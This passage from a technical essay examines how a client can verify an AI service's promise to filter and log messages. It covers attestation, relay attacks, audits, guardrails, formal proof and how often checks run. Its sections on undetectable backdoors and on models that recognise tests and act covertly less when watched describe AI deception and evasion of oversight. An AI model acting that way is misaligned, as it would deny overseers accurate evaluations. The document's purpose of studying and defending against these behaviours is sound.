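The client might hope to notice changes in the parts that a company leaves unmeasured by watching their names and version numbers. Ristea and Mavroudis collected their 69,600 responses to test OpenAI's most detailed label, a code called the system fingerprint. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Over two months, the researchers sent 11,600 requests for each of the six model names, in batches of 100. They kept the prompt, account, network address and random seed fixed, and used the least random sampling setting. Any variation in the code therefore came from OpenAI's side.

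| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, dated November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, dated August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, no date | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, dated April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, no date | 7.2% | 223 |

Under every name, each code appeared in less than a fifth of the responses. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names leads to a configuration stable enough for safety claims to stay bound to it. The study covers one provider and older models, and OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated. In any case, a label that no hardware signs is a poor substitute for a measurement.

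A client can also monitor behavior without the company's cooperation by regularly sending the same test questions and comparing the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that a provider who recognizes the questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before, so they suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them over time. Such tests could alert the client to a change in the unmeasured model, though the promise to filter and log does not depend on that model.

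### Which machine the report describes

A complete and current measurement doesn't help the client if it describes a different machine from the one handling the client's messages. Most secure internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which a server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key, so the client knows whose server it has reached. Attested TLS adds an attestation report and ties it to a key for the connection.

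*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes two designs for attested TLS, one from Intel and one from an IETF draft. Both send the attestation report in place of the ordinary certificate. The client learns that a genuine chip with the approved software holds the key, but not who owns the chip. This makes a diversion attack possible. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF draft, describes an attacker who controls the network and has extracted the attestation key from any one machine in the world. Even if the company's own machines are secure, the attacker can redirect the client's connection to the compromised machine and use the stolen key to sign whatever measurement the client expects.

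In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the company's machine, obtains its genuine report, and presents it to the client over a separate connection. A client that accepts the report has verified one machine but is talking to another. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the attacker can forward requests to the real service so that everything appears to work. Under the agreement, the attacker could then add its own unfiltered messages to those the real service had filtered.

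When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp, an attacker could have diverted users' phones to another machine, because the phones did not check which chip had signed a report. Keys from compromised AMD processors were available online, and AMD still issued certificates for those chips that were valid for seven years. The reports also contained no nonce, so an attacker who stole one connection key could have reused it, with its report, indefinitely. Meta now prevents this by including a random value from each connection, but an attacker with a chip's signing key can sign new values too. Meta also lists its own chips' certificates in an external log, which Hess and colleagues count as a partial fix. Outsiders can search the log for chips known to be compromised but cannot confirm that the rest are secure.

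The researchers reported diversion attacks to the IETF's TLS working group in February 2025. They had modeled the draft in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and found that the draft broke server authentication. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending the attestation report after the ordinary TLS exchange has finished, which lets the client keep the usual certificate check. The IETF has since created a working group for attested TLS, called SEAT. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

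There is no agreed solution yet. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a short summary of a report in The Register, states that researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection and that none prevented relay attacks. It also lists WhatsApp's system among those affected but does not clearly separate relay from diversion. *TEE Anchor* (2026), by contrast, argues that a relay requires a physical attack on a machine if the report includes the server's certificate as well as a nonce. It also adds proof of which organization the machine belongs to. Gu, Chen and colleagues instead attest that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the confidential virtual machine, and they block outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

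Until the standards settle, the client can combine several checks. It should verify the company's ordinary certificate and the report on the same connection, and require the report to include that certificate's key and a fresh value from the connection. It should also get a list of the company's chips and check that each report's signer is on it. Hess and colleagues advise reading the chip's identity from the manufacturer's certificate, because an attacker who can forge a report can put any identity in it. From these checks the client can learn which machine answered, but not whether the company runs a second copy elsewhere.

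## Linking the attested code to behavior on inputs not yet seen

A measurement identifies a program but does not describe what the program does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, called this the most critical shortcoming of attestation. A relying party wants to know whether the software on a distant machine will follow some policy, but the report certifies only which executable is running there. To infer the program's behavior from its identity, the relying party has to trust whoever wrote or reviewed the program.

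To close this gap in the 90-day agreement, the security firm has to establish the behavior premise. This premise is that the measured filter and logging code will work on every message until day 90, including messages nobody has written yet.

### The same model on different inputs

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its output depends on the prompt, any documents and tool results that the software adds to it, what the system has stored from earlier conversations, and the random numbers that help pick each word. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once developers connect it to tools and a lasting memory, so its capability comes from the surrounding software as much as from the model.

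Suppose the company had also promised that its AI would never reveal the client's contract price. A toy model adds up weights for features of the input, and the total determines whether it answers a question.

| Feature of the input | Weight |
|---|---|
| The question is about the contract price | −4 |
| The sender claims to work in finance | +3 |
| Stored memory describes the sender as an auditor | +2 |

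Suppose a model computes a total from its input and answers if the total is above zero. When a stranger asks for the price, the total is −4 and the model refuses. Another person asks the same question but claims to work in finance, and he told the system in an earlier conversation that he is an auditor. The total is now +1, so the model reveals the price. The weights and their hash are identical in both cases.

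Random sampling makes the promise even harder to keep. If the toy model instead reveals the price with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)), the stranger succeeds 1.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 84 percent.

The machine could hash the stored memory along with the weights. The firm would then know which memory produced a given answer, but it would still need to know how the model behaves with that memory and with anything added to it later.

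### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem in Rice's 1953 paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, limits what an algorithm can determine about a program's behavior from its code. Let φₚ be the function that a program p computes. It is a partial function, because p may run forever on some inputs and return nothing. Let S be the set of computable partial functions that have the property of interest, such as "returns only filtered messages". If S contains at least one computable partial function but not all of them, then no algorithm can take any program p, always finish, and correctly answer whether φₚ is in S.

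The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will finish. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever sends an unfiltered message. Given a program M that sends nothing, one can write a new program that runs M and then sends an unfiltered message. The new program sends that message exactly when M finishes, so the tool could be used to determine whether M finishes.

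The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code matches its specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the inputs and the running time are bounded, because one could in principle try every case. A single pass through a neural network is bounded in this way, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. There are about 10^2408 different messages of 1,000 bytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reasoned about whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. They verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 nodes each, which is tiny by current standards. They also proved that the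 general problem for such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the network grows.

Developers can also write programs that are easy to check. The company could put all its sending code in one routine, make that routine call the filter first, and give no other part of the program access to the network. A simple tool can confirm this structure by reading the code. The tool would reject some harmless programs that do the same job in another style, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker that makes only this kind of error.

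### Tests tied to a hash

The most familiar evidence about an AI model's behavior is a test result. A client usually can't tell whether the tester examined the model now in service, or whether the company reported the score honestly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems by running the test inside a TEE. Their design has three steps:

1. The model's owner may first compress the model inside a TEE so that it needs less memory. The TEE signs the hashes of the original and the compressed version, which shows that one came from the other.
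2. The owner sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and test questions. The TEE runs the test, signs a report that contains the hashes of all three and the score, and publishes the report in a log.
3. When a customer uses the service, the TEE hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a report that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

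The owner never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights. Each customer session also starts with an empty memory, which removes one source of variation but would not work for a service that remembers earlier conversations.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

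| Setup | Words or word parts per second | Cost per 100,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Same hourly price, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the second row. The enclave in the first row costs about 48 times as much. Most of the expense comes from running the model on an ordinary processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later work on such hardware achieved much lower overhead, so cost is no longer the main objection.

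A more lasting problem is that a score supports only limited conclusions. The first three rows use the same compressed model, but its accuracy varies by four percentage points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. With 500 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around 51.4 percent runs from about 47 to 56 percent. The uncompressed model scored clearly higher than the compressed one, though the two setups also differed in other ways. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could have the compressed version audited and then deploy the original. The signed hashes would show that the two versions are related, but not that they behave alike, so a client should insist on a test of the deployed version.

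A system that passes every test may still fail on other messages. If it fails on a fraction p of all messages, the chance of seeing no failures in n random messages is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 500 tests without a failure, the firm can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.6 percent, or 6,000 failures per million messages. To support a promise of at most one failure in a million, it would need about three million tests without a failure.

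Even that calculation assumes that the test messages are a random sample of the messages the service will receive over the next 90 days. Nobody can sample messages that haven't been sent yet. The firm can sample recent traffic instead and hope that customers, and anyone trying to defeat the filter, keep sending similar messages.

### Attesting a property instead of a program

Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting the desired property directly. The hardware measures a trusted runtime that executes portable programs, such as the Java virtual machine, and the runtime then examines or controls the application for the relying party. For example, it could check that the application uses a restricted interface that forbids arbitrary network connections, or it could watch the application's inputs as it runs. Different applications could pass the same check, and the relying party would not have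 to approve a new hash after a harmless update. The relying party still has to trust the runtime based on its hash, so the gap between code and behavior remains for the runtime, but one well-studied runtime can serve many applications.

Sadeghi and Stüble made a related proposal in the same year, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, but for a different reason. They worried that a film distributor who could see exactly which operating system a customer ran could refuse to deal with anyone who used Linux. They wanted a report to show only that a platform has a property, such as strict separation between processes. A trusted third party would evaluate configurations and certify which of them have the property. Bechtold (2005) explains in *Property-based Remote Attestation* that this approach translates the properties a relying party demands into concrete configurations, and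 configurations back into properties.

The third party still has to find out whether a configuration has the property. Sadeghi and Stüble call this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. In the long term, they hoped for proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof, which the recipient's computer can check. They added that even the companies that demanded properties could not state them formally at the time.

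In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) applied attestation to machine learning. A measured program, called a measurer, runs inside an enclave. It computes a property of a model and signs the result with the hashes of the model and the test data. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. One fairness measure compares how often the model gives a certain answer to members of two groups. A robustness measure repeats the accuracy test on examples that the measurer has slightly altered to mislead the model. Another attestation binds one input to the model and its output. The prototype handled small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million parameters. Asokan, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that the added time for an evaluation is no more than 0.35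 percent.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this to large language models on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. For common operations, the extra measurements added less than 11 percent overhead compared with running the same work in a TEE without them. Some data sets are too large to fit in protected memory, so the host stores them and could change a record between the moment the TEE hashes it and the moment the model uses it. To prevent this, the TEE hashes each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result every time. *PAL\*M* instead turns each record's hash into a number and multiplies the numbers together. If three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. Each hash also includes the record's position in the data set, so the host cannot pass off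 one record as another. The multiplication is done in a very large finite field, where nobody knows how to find a false set of records with the same product.

This method is slow. It took up about two thirds of the running time when analyzing or preparing a data set, but that work needs to be done only once per data set.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also define an attestation for conversations. The report contains hashes of the question, the model, the answer and the full history of the session, so a verifier can check that an answer came from that model with that history. In the toy model above, such a report would show whether the memory described the sender as an auditor. A verifier could then explain why the model revealed the price, but only after it had done so.

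These systems attest to less than the word "property" suggests. The hardware signs a statement that a model got a certain score on certain data, which is a claim about a past computation. Duddu and colleagues suggest combining attestations into a chain. A trusted organization certifies the test data, one attestation gives the model's accuracy on those data, and another shows that an answer came from the same model. The client can then conclude that the answer came from a model that did well on a reputable test. One of their models predicted incomes from census data with 81 percent accuracy, so roughly one in five of its answers could be wrong even if every attestation in the chain were valid.

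### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Average scores are least informative when somebody has planted a flaw. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company paid to train a classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient method will find.

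"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two main ways for a company that trains a model to hide a backdoor in it. The first works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The company adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input that anyone else would take for noise. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever answer the company wants. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from one without the check. An examiner who could read the model's code might notice the check.

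The second construction hides the backdoor from an examiner who has the complete weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which draws part of the network at random and trains the rest. The dishonest company follows the method exactly, except that it draws the random part from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish the result from an honest network, the examiner would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

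Even if attestation guarantees that an auditing firm has the exact weights file in service, the firm may study it for months and still be unable to rule out a backdoor. The constructions do not show that any deployed model has a backdoor, since somebody has to plant it, and the proof for the second construction covers networks much simpler than those behind current language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to current systems. It describes a backdoor built into a transformer, the type of network most language models use, that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights.

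Attested training might offer some protection. The second construction works only if the company chooses the random numbers, so a measured training program that generates its own would prevent it. But the company could still plant a backdoor through the training data, such as by adding documents that teach the model to respond to a secret phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defense that adds noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which can disable a trigger made of very small changes. It is less clear how to do this with text, where changing a single word can change the meaning.

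### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave differently under test even if nobody planted a backdoor. Its input may contain clues that it is being evaluated, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

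In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. They also had evidence that this awareness caused part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 lists models' growing ability to tell tests from real use among the reasons testing before release has become less reliable.

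Attestation does not help here, because the weights and their hash are the same during the test and afterwards. The secrecy in Schnabl and colleagues' design does not help either, because it stops the owner from training on the questions but the model still reads them during the test. The firm could make its tests more realistic by using past customer messages, or it could examine a random sample of real messages from the log while the agreement is in force. The second method largely avoids the problem, since the model has no special clue that it is being tested, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

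### A measured wrapper around an unmeasured model

The client can avoid many of these difficulties by relying on a program that controls what the model's output can do. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, a measured wrapper passes everything a private agent produces through a public guardrail. The wrapper does this regardless of the prompt, the memory or the random numbers, even if the model has a backdoor or detects that it is not being tested. Ansari adds that fine-tuning can remove the safety behavior a developer trained into a model, whereas controls outside the model can survive it.

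Jin and colleagues put the wrapper's delay at 34 percent on average. The wrapper also needs a more expensive server. Theirs cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary server that could run the same agent. Most of the difference comes from the extra memory the enclave needs.

Their tampering tests are strong evidence that the guardrail ran, but the evidence that it works is much weaker. Besides missing nearly half of the unsafe examples, Llama Guard 3 raised many false alarms, and 41 percent of the examples that it flagged were harmless. A common summary of the two kinds of error is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe examples that it flagged):

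F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A perfect guardrail would score 1. These figures come from a standard data set, and a determined developer could do more damage than they suggest. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can run a private copy and keep rewording harmful content until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a valid proof for every answer. They suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that independent researchers have tested and recommended.

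The measurement in the experiments also covered the wrapper but not the model it relied on, Llama Guard 3. An outside provider's service ran that model and returned a verdict on the text the wrapper sent. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. In the 90-day agreement, the security firm should require the filter to run inside the measured virtual machine, because otherwise the company could keep the wrapper intact and arrange for the outside service to approve everything.

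### Proof and its critics

We still need evidence that the wrapper's own code works on every message. A proof is realistic here because the program is small and its required behavior is precisely defined. Suppose the sending program keeps two marks for each message, "filtered" and "logged", and can take only four kinds of step.

| Step | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | None | Stores a new message with both marks off |
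| Filter | The message passes the filter | Turns on "filtered" |
| Log | The client has confirmed the log entry | Turns on "logged" |
| Send | Both marks are on | Sends the message |

The firm wants to prove that every message the program has sent has both marks on. This is true at the start because the program has sent nothing. The first three steps send nothing and never turn a mark off. The fourth sends only messages with both marks on. By Lamport's method for safety properties, the claim holds after any number of steps. The proof does not depend on what a message contains, so it covers the messages of day 60 as well as those of day one.

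The proof also makes its assumptions easy to see. The firm must confirm that no step lets the AI edit a stored message after the filter has approved it, because the marks would then describe the old text. It must also confirm that the AI has no other way to send messages, such as a tool, and that the compiled program matches the four steps.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend this kind of assurance to advanced AI. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control systems more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and needs only a short program. People could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI write both the software and the proof, and accept the software only if their own checker accepted the proof. Since nobody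 knows how to prove much about large neural networks directly, Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They also propose hardware that refuses to run a program without a valid proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a proof would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead give only an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model need only describe the program and the machine it runs on for the promise to filter and log, but it would have to describe how people form beliefs for a promise that an AI will never mislead anyone.

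In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can work for the dangers people worry about most. He points out that a proof gives certainty about a system of symbols, not about the physical world they represent. Such dangers, like a new pathogen, involve bodies and societies that are too complex to model in enough detail, and nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately. A proof about a physical machine would also require repeated inspections to confirm that the machine still matches its description. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time to help.

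Dalrymple and colleagues could accept the first of these points, since they promise a guarantee only relative to the world model. A rough model may also be enough if it errs on the side of caution, for example by treating every unfiltered message as harmful. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether people can state the promise they care about without modeling people, bodies or markets. Dickson's objections are strong against a general promise to do no harm, but much weaker against a promise that one routine will always run before another.

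Recent results favor proof for promises of that narrower kind. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs of correctness. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, a programming language that automates much of the proof, but 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it. AI has improved since then, so current rates are probably higher. The programs were mostly small and their specifications were already written, so they were much closer to the sending routine in the agreement than to a language model.

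Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover, to show that an attacker who controls the network cannot use their attestation protocol to pass off a false attestation as genuine. The proof assumes that the processor and the graphics chip work as described, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. It therefore does not cover an attacker who extracts a key from the chip, which is a practical example of Dickson's first objection.

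For the 90-day agreement, the firm should ask for a machine-checked proof that nothing leaves the program before filtering and logging, and attach it to the measurement of that exact program. If the client also cares how many harmful messages the filter catches, the firm will have to estimate the rate by testing and give a margin of error.

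## Deciding how long a report stays good

A proof that the filter handles every message correctly is useful on day 60 only if the same filter is still running then. A report from day one supports this persistence premise less as time passes, so the client needs a rule for when a report expires and a way to get a new one.

### A limit on age

The IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues gives a simple rule. The relying party may act on the verifier's result as long as

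time of use − time of appraisal < threshold

where the time of appraisal is when the verifier examined the report. The relying party chooses the threshold. Suppose the security firm finishes its appraisal at noon and the client has set a threshold of one hour. The client may send work to the AI service at 12:40 but not at 13:05. The firm can also put an expiry time in its result.

Because this rule starts counting at the appraisal, the firm needs its own limit on how old a report may be when it arrives. The two limits add up, so if the firm accepts reports up to five minutes old and the client accepts results up to an hour old, the client may act on a report made 65 minutes earlier.

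No threshold removes the risk entirely, because the machine can change right after it makes the report. The verifier's policy can change too, for example if a chip vendor revokes a key a minute after the firm accepted a signature from it. Birkholz and colleagues describe the goal as only narrowing the report's age to something the recipient will accept.

### Three ways to date a report

The machine can add a signed timestamp, which the verifier compares with its own clock. This takes only one message, but it requires a clock that the host cannot alter. Birkholz and colleagues observed in 2023 that many TEEs had none. If the company could alter the clock, it could set it forward to day 60 on day 2, have the approved software sign a report, and present that report on day 60. Even without tampering, if the machine's clock is ten minutes fast, a report that is twelve minutes old appears to be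 two minutes old.

Newer hardware can provide a trustworthy clock. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a counter in AMD's processors that the host cannot influence. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it gets an authenticated time over the network and uses the counter to keep time from there. It can then refuse expired software.

A nonce works without a clock on the machine, but the verifier must record when it sent each one, because an answer that arrives a day later may be almost a day old. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which each nonce can have an expiry time in seconds.

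If the host can predict the nonces, it can collect signed reports in advance. Leaving the nonce out is worse, because an attacker can then reuse one stolen report indefinitely, as Trail of Bits warned about WhatsApp's original design.

The third method uses epoch identifiers, which a distributor periodically sends to all machines and verifiers. Everyone receives the same value, and each machine includes the latest one in its reports. The verifier accepts the current value, and perhaps the previous one to allow for slow delivery. It doesn't have to keep a separate nonce for each machine, which helps when there are thousands of machines.

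Everyone then depends on the distributor, which *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) calls the Epoch Bell. The paper warns that anyone who steals the Bell's signing key can issue values that look fresh. An attacker on the network can also delay new values, so that the verifier keeps accepting reports from before a machine was compromised. An epoch that is too long lets a machine make a report in a good state and release it after the state has changed, but if the epoch is too short, honest reports from distant machines arrive too late.

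For the 90-day agreement, with one service and one verifier, nonces are the easiest choice.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

A fresh nonce shows that a report was signed recently, but not that its measurements were taken recently. Tschofenig and colleagues give the example of a bootloader, whose measurement normally changes only when somebody updates it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that the launch measurement on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX covers only the initial state. A report on day 60 can therefore contain a nonce from a few seconds earlier and a measurement from day one.

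If the machine reports how long it waited between taking a measurement and signing it, the verifier can include that delay:

(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

Suppose a report's signature is 20 seconds old and its measurement is 59 days old. The report passes a one-hour limit on the signature's age but fails the same limit on the measurement's age. The verifier has to trust the machine about the measurement's age, because the nonce is not evidence of it.

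An old start-up measurement can still be accurate. Replacing the bootloader has no effect until the machine restarts, and a restart produces a new measurement, so the value from day one still describes how the machine started. But that value becomes misleading if an attacker alters the filter in memory. The firm could set separate limits, such as a few minutes for the signature and a week for the start-up measurements. The company would then have to restart the machine every week, which would also remove any changes that existed only in memory.

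### Between the check and the use

Security researchers call this gap the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. The verifier checks the machine at one moment and relies on it later. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, names nonces as the common countermeasure. Nonces stop an attacker who requests a report, infects the machine, and then submits the earlier report, but they don't stop malware that restores the approved program before the machine takes its next measurement.

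Keeping the schedule secret may not help either. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that the verifier's request arrives over an untrusted network, so malware can watch for it and erase itself before the measurement begins.

A device could instead measure itself so often that malware never has time to act between measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon estimated how much processor time this would take on a small device with 4 kilobytes of program memory. One measurement takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. They assumed that the fastest malware needs a million cycles to infect the device, do its work and disappear. The device must therefore start a new measurement before its normal program has run for a million cycles, so that program gets less than 1 million of every 4.6 million cycles, or about 22 percent. Real malware may be faster, which would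 leave the program even less time.

Their own solution records when the program memory last changed, and one version works on devices without a clock. After any change to the program, the hardware stores the verifier's next challenge in a place that software cannot write to. Suppose the verifier sends a challenge every day, and the record still contains the challenge from day 1. If malware replaces the program on day 5 and restores it an hour later, the hardware stores the next challenge, and the verifier sees that something changed. Malware cannot hide by erasing itself, because that also changes the program memory. However, the design is for very simple processors and does not record changes to data.

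A server can block unapproved programs instead of waiting for a verifier to find them. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a system built for AMD's confidential virtual machines, in which a monitor has higher privileges than the guest's operating system. The monitor hashes each program file or library before it can run, compares the hash with an approved list, and records the decision in a log that a verifier can check. This would stop the company from loading an altered filter on day 20. It would not stop a change to a settings file, because the monitor checks only executable code.

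### How often to check

Suppose the firm checks the machine at random times, once an hour on average, and the company runs an altered filter for t hours. If we divide that time into n short intervals, the chance of a check in any one of them is about λt/n, where λ is the average number of checks per hour. The chance of no check during the whole time is about (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter.

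| Length of the deviation | Escapes hourly checks | Escapes checks every 10 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | e^(−5/60) ≈ 92% | 61% |
| 30 minutes | 61% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 0.25% |
| 6 hours | e^(−6) ≈ 0.25% | Practically never |

To catch a five-minute deviation with 95 percent probability, the firm would have to check every 100 seconds on average, or about 78,000 times in 90 days. This is practical if each report takes a tenth of a second, as it did in the guardrail experiments by Jin and colleagues.

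Hourly checks are much better at catching repeated cheating. If the company deviates for five minutes every day, that adds up to seven and a half hours over 90 days, and the chance of escaping every check is e^(−7.5), or about 0.06 percent. But a company that needs to send only one unfiltered message can choose when to send it and will probably avoid detection.

These figures apply only to deviations that the measurement would show. If the company switches off the filter through an unmeasured settings file, every check still succeeds, however often it runs. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, experimented with Keylime and Linux's file measurements and warned on a Linux mailing list in February 2025 that the measurement log may also omit some of what a machine has run.

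The company must also be unable to predict the checks. If they come on the hour, it can run other code for 50 minutes in between with no risk. With the random schedule in the table, the time since the last check doesn't help the company predict the next one. The firm should also require an answer within seconds, so that the company has no time to restore the approved virtual machine. And it must send the check over the connection that delivers the service, or the company could keep one approved virtual machine running just to answer checks.

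There is no accepted standard for the interval between checks. *ESAU* (2026) reports that Keylime checks every two seconds by default, which is hard to achieve across a large network of small devices. *ESAU*'s own system for such networks checks every 30 minutes to an hour.

The client also needs to know that the checks are still running. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-3500 keylime* describes a flaw in Keylime versions before 6.5.1 in which an unhandled error could stop the checks while the software still listed the machine as correctly attested. The firm should therefore give the client the time of the last successful check, and the client should treat the machine as unverified once that check is too old.

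### Keys that lapse without renewal

A failed check only alerts the client to a problem. For a failure to stop the service automatically, the machine must depend on something it can get only by passing. Tschofenig and colleagues describe an exchange in which a certificate authority provides a nonce, the machine generates a key pair and returns a report containing the nonce, and the authority issues a certificate only after verifying the report. If the certificate lasts an hour, the machine has to pass again within the hour. Keylime's *Attestation Security* mentions a similar arrangement, in which a key broker releases the keys to an encrypted data store only after verifying the system.

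Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter version, a watchdog timer in protected hardware that restarts the machine unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It is meant to stop malware from keeping control of a device by preventing a restart.

In the 90-day agreement, the approved program could generate a signing key and keep it only in the virtual machine's protected memory. It would sign each message after filtering and logging it. The firm would issue one-hour certificates for that key, and the client would reject any message without a valid signature. If the company swapped in an altered virtual machine for five minutes, that machine would not have the key, so the client would reject its messages even if no check took place during the swap.

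With a single report on day one, the client has to predict that the approved code will stay in place for 90 days. With renewable certificates, the system has to keep showing that it is running approved code in order to continue operating, and the client relies on each result for only an hour. Renewal is still vulnerable to attacks that don't change the measurement. An attacker who corrupts the running program in memory could use the key and keep renewing the certificate, while one who copies the key could sign messages elsewhere until the certificate expires.

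A lapsed certificate stops the client from accepting further messages, but it cannot recall messages already sent or retrieve leaked data. It also doesn't affect messages to people who never ask for a certificate, though the promise covers those too. Decryption keys are harder to withdraw, because anyone who has copied one can still read the old data after the broker stops releasing the key. The broker can protect only new data, by encrypting it with a new key.

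Automatic expiry can also interrupt an honest service. Hourly renewals over 90 days mean 2,160 checks. If one check in a thousand fails for a harmless reason, such as a lost network message, the company can expect about two interruptions, and the chance of at least one is 88 percent. If the machine instead tries to renew its one-hour certificate every 20 minutes, the service stops only after three failures in a row. This would almost never happen if the failures were independent, but an outage at the security firm would make all three fail. The service could survive an outage of just under 40 minutes. A certificate valid for a day would survive most outages, but it would give a thief who copied the key up to a day to use it.

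Anyone who can block the connection between the machine and the firm can shut the service down. This does not break the promise to filter and log, because a stopped machine processes no requests, but it could seriously harm a client that depends on the answers. The firm should treat a missing response differently from a wrong measurement. If the machine does not respond, the firm can keep trying until the certificate expires. If the machine returns an unapproved measurement, the firm should revoke the certificate immediately, and the agreement should specify what the company then owes.

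## Keeping identity continuous through software updates

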